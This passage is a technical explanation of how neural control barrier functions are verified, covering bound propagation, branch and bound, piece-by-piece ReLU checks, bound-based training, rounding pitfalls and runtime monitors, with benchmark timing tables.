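Interval arithmetic is simpler and bounds each unit separately. On the right half it would return 0.7 − 1 + 0 = −0.3, because it lets x be 1 in the first unit and 0.5 or less in the second. The linear bounds avoid this error by keeping x as a shared variable until the end.

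Branch and bound repeats the splitting until every box has a positive bound, a violation turns up or time runs out. A common rule is to cut along the coordinate with the largest product of |a_i| and side length, since the linear bound varies most along it. Li and colleagues report that a graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of boxes at once.

α,β-CROWN usually begins with projected gradient descent from a large batch of starts, because a single violation makes any attempt at proof pointless. If that search finds no violation, the program tries one bounding pass on the whole domain, then starts splitting the domain into smaller boxes and searching again inside them. If every side of an n-dimensional box is halved, a well that lies inside one of the pieces fills 2^n times as large a share of that piece as it did of the original box, so a random start in that piece is far more likely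 to find it.

The search also makes it faster to find the lowest margin. Any value the search finds is an upper bound on the true minimum, so the program can discard every box whose lower bound is above that value. When time runs out, the minimum lies between the lowest remaining bound and the lowest value found. Even a negative lower bound on the rate margin can be useful, because if it also holds just outside the safe set, it limits how far h can fall below zero under the best available inputs.

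### Bounds for the rate margin

For the rate margin, the program also has to bound the gradient of h and its product with the dynamics. To bound the gradient, α,β-CROWN adds the steps of backpropagation to the network and treats them as further operations. For a product pq with p ≥ p₀ and q ≥ q₀, it starts from the fact that (p − p₀)(q − q₀) cannot be negative and rearranges this to

pq ≥ q₀p + p₀q − p₀q₀.

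The right-hand side is linear in p and q, so the propagation can continue through it.

The condition applies only in the curved region where h ≥ 0, but the program works on boxes. Li and colleagues therefore prove that at every state in a box around the safe set, either h is negative or the rate margin is at least zero. The program can finish with a small box as soon as it proves that one of the two holds throughout that box.

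*Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) develops a similar method for barriers with smooth units such as tanh. The method divides the domain into triangles, or their higher-dimensional equivalents, and splits an inconclusive one along its longest edge. It approximates the dynamics in each region by a linear function plus a bounded error. The paper compares it with dReal, a general solver for nonlinear formulas over the real numbers, on the same networks. The systems had two to four state variables, and the bounds were computed on a graphics card with 6 GB of memory.

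| Units in each hidden layer | Regions examined | Bound propagation | dReal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64, 64 | 1,432 | 1.66 s | 635 s |
| 64, 64 | 3,554 | 5.83 s | 1,820 s |
| 64, 64 | 25,446 | 25.4 s | timed out |
| 128, 256, 128 | 9,142 | 145 s | timed out |
| 64, 64, 8 | 4,608 | 5.86 s | not applicable |
| 64, 64 | 3,026,098 | 2,147 s | not applicable |

Bound propagation certified all six barriers over the whole domain. Four of the networks have the same layers, but the slowest of them took about 1,300 times as long to certify as the fastest, mostly because it needed more regions. Vertovec and colleagues found that the mesh had to be finest where h or the rate margin is close to zero, so a barrier that meets its conditions by a wide margin is much quicker to certify.

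A margin that only just reaches zero may be impossible to prove this way. For example, the braking car's barrier has a rate margin of exactly zero along the whole boundary, so any error in the straight-line approximation puts the bound below zero, and splitting never removes the error completely. The tester can instead prove a slightly weaker condition, such as a margin above −0.001, and leave a matching gap between the boundary and the unsafe states.

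### Checking a ReLU barrier piece by piece

A program can check a ReLU barrier without approximating h, because on each flat-sided piece of the state space h(x) = w·x + b, with a constant gradient w. Whether trajectories can leave the safe set depends only on the pieces that contain part of its boundary.

Ren and colleagues prove an exact criterion for systems without a free input, ẋ = f(x). Provided that the zero level is the edge of the safe set, trajectories stay inside the set if and only if w·f(x) ≥ 0 at every boundary state of every such piece. Pieces that the boundary touches only at a corner don't count. The check applies equally to pieces of any size, including a sliver with the wrong slope that random starts would almost never hit.

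The program finds the pieces that contain boundary without enumerating every piece. It takes one state with h > 0 and one with h < 0 and repeatedly halves the segment between them until it has located a piece that contains boundary. For each face of that piece, it solves a linear program to determine whether the boundary crosses the face. If it does, the program adds the neighbouring piece to a list of pieces to check in the same way. The process ends when there are no new pieces to add. It covers only one connected boundary, so a separate region of safe states needs its own starting pair.

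On each piece, the program then minimises w·f(x) along the boundary. If f is linear, a linear program finds the true minimum. If f is nonlinear, an ordinary solver may stop at a local minimum, so only a negative value is conclusive. Ren and colleagues pass the remaining cases to dReal. A result of "no violation" from dReal is a proof. The other possible result means only that a violation exists within a numerical tolerance, which leaves the barrier undecided.

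Control inputs make the creases between pieces harder to check. At a crease, h has several gradients, and there must be an input that works for the direction the state will actually move in. If n pieces meet at a point, they form up to 2^n − 1 combinations. Zhang and colleagues' method first tries quick tests that are sufficient but not necessary, such as whether a zero input makes h rise, and solves the full problem only where these tests fail.

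| State variables | Hidden layers × units | Boundary pieces | SEEV | Earlier exact method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 × 512 | 15 | 3.3 s | 631 s |
| 3 | 1 × 128 | 5,778 | 20.6 s | 207 s |
| 6 | 4 × 8 | 4,918 | 60.1 s | 299 s |
| 8 | 4 × 16 | 3,984 | 22.4 s | over 3 hours |

The number of hidden units is a poor predictor of the computation required. In two dimensions, a network with 1,024 hidden units had only 15 boundary pieces, while a network with 32 units in six dimensions had 4,918.

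Zhang and colleagues also reduce the number of pieces during training. They group training states near the boundary into clusters and penalise the network when states in the same cluster activate different units. In one six-variable network, a strong penalty cut the boundary pieces from more than 6,200 to 627 without shrinking the share of the permitted region that the barrier covers. With two layers of 16 units, verification timed out without the penalty, and even the strongest penalty setting left 13,930 pieces.

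In tests by Ren and colleagues on a system with six state variables, enlarging the network from two layers of 8 units to two layers of 12 multiplied the running time by 89. They compared their program with the earlier exact method, so the tests do not show whether it is faster than SEEV. The quadcopter with a pendulum, for which Liu and colleagues trained a barrier, has ten state variables, more than any system in either set of tests.

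### Training on bounds

Verification is easier if the network has learned to be easy to bound. Propagation consists of ordinary matrix operations, so the lower bound on a box has a gradient with respect to the weights, and training can raise the bound directly. Suppose that boxes B₁ to B_N cover the domain and that b_i is the computed lower bound on the margin in B_i. The loss is the average of the terms

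max(0, −b_i).

If this loss is zero, no b_i is negative, so the margin is at least zero on every box and therefore on the whole domain. The set-based training of barrier certificates mentioned at the start relies on the same principle. The proof requires the bounds for all boxes to be computed with the final weights, because an average collected while the weights were changing combines results from different networks.

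The loss can also penalise a barrier that has no violations. In the two-unit example, the bound on the whole interval was −0.05 although the margin never fell below 0.2, so training would change a network that needed no repair. Splitting the interval removes the penalty without changing the weights. Li and colleagues split a box into smaller ones during training when its bound stays negative. They often add a loss on violations found by gradient search, and this search also works better in smaller boxes. For a planar quadrotor, they report that verifying a network trained this way took a fifth of the time needed for one trained with counterexamples.

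### What a proof takes for granted

A proof about the rate margin holds only for the equations used to compute the margin. If those equations assume a dry road, a verifier would correctly certify the braking car's barrier for that road, but the proof would not apply on ice.

If the equations are only approximate, the tester can include the error in the condition. Suppose the true velocity of the state differs from the model's by a vector of length at most ε. The rate of change of h can then be lower than predicted by at most ε|∇h|, so it suffices to prove that the model satisfies the rate condition with a margin of at least ε|∇h|. If |∇h| = 10 and ε = 0.01, the required margin is 0.1. Vertovec and colleagues note that linear bounds also work when the dynamics are a neural network. The tester still has to justify ε, and data from the real system usually supports it only at states the system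 has visited.

Scale is a harder limit for barriers on the hidden states of language models. Halving the range of each of a thousand coordinates once produces 2^1000 boxes, about 10^301. Some verifiers split on the units inside the network instead, which helps if few units can change sign. A single bounding pass around one hidden state is computationally feasible, but its result does not carry over to the next prompt.

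Verifiers can have bugs too, and the benchmark with planted failures exposed wrong proofs from three of them. A barrier verifier could plausibly go wrong when bounding an input's contribution to the rate margin. For an input between −r and r, this contribution is r|a|, where a is the input's effect on h. If a is known only to lie between −1 and 1, the valid lower bound on the contribution is zero. Code that inserts the lower end of the range into the formula would get r × |−1| = r instead, and could certify a state where the motor has no effect.

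Rounding can separate the proved function from the one that runs. Consider

h(x) = 0.5 + [(x + 100,000,000) − 100,000,000] − x

for x between −1 and 1. In exact arithmetic h is always 0.5. Standard 32-bit numbers near 100 million are 8 apart, so the computer rounds the first sum back to 100 million and the bracket becomes zero. The deployed program therefore returns 0.5 − x, which is negative for every x above 0.5, and a proof in exact arithmetic would not reveal it.

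Training is unlikely to produce weights like these, but someone who wants to deceive a verifier could choose them. In an ordinary network, rounding matters mainly when the proved slack is tiny. A careful verifier rounds lower bounds down and upper bounds up at each step, and follows the same order of operations as the deployed code. Running a gradient search on the deployed program after the proof is also useful, since in this example a quarter of all random starts would be violations.

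### Using a partial proof

A verifier that runs out of time still returns two lists of boxes, those it has cleared and those it has not. Any violation must lie in a box on the second list, so the tester can draw all further starts from those boxes. In the four-dimensional one-well example, a search over the whole input box needs 97,000 restarts for a 95% chance of success. If the verifier has cleared 99% of that box by volume and the well lies entirely in the rest, about 970 restarts are enough.

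Declaring the uncleared boxes unsafe does not by itself make the remainder a safe set, because the remainder has a new boundary that nobody has checked. If an engineer cuts away the leaning load's violations above x = 1.1, the load at x = 1.1 still moves outwards at a speed of 0.1 with the motor at its limit.

A map of the uncertified parts of the boundary is more useful. If the verifier has proved that, under the controller in use, h is rising at every boundary state outside a few patches, a trajectory can leave the safe set only through one of those patches. The engineer can search the patches more intensively, simulate backwards from each one to see which operating states lead to it, or add a rule that keeps the system away from them.

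### Checks while the system runs

The system visits only some of its possible states, and a monitor can test those as the system reaches them. The simplest monitor computes the rate margin at the current state and switches to a backup controller if the margin is negative. If the allowed inputs form a box and the dynamics are known, computing the margin takes little more than one forward and one backward pass through the network.

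This monitor can raise the alarm too late. For the leaning load with α(h) = h, it still reports no problem at x = 1.05, where the motor can no longer control the load.

A monitor that looks ahead avoids the delay. With the motor pushing inwards at full strength, a load starting at x₀ follows x(t) = 1 + (x₀ − 1)e^t. From 0.9 it returns to zero after 2.3 units of time, and the motor can hold it there. From 1.05 it passes 1.2 after 1.39 units. Before each action, the program simulates the backup controller from the state the action would lead to. If the backup brings the load back to zero, the program takes the action. Otherwise, it runs the backup from the current state, which the previous check showed would work.

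As long as the first state passes the check and the model is accurate, this keeps the load under control even if h is not a valid barrier, because the program does not carry out the bad actions that h may lead to. The method requires a simulation at every step, and if there are disturbances, the simulation has to cover all the paths they could cause.

Errors in the model need a separate check, which compares the predicted change in h with the measured change. Under full braking on ice at 20 metres per second, the car's h falls by 15 per second instead of staying constant, so after a tenth of a second it is about 1.5 below the prediction. The check can detect this without knowing the road surface. The warning helps only if the driver brakes early enough. The car needs 100 metres to stop, so a short test of the brakes leaves enough room at 150 metres from the wall but not at 50.
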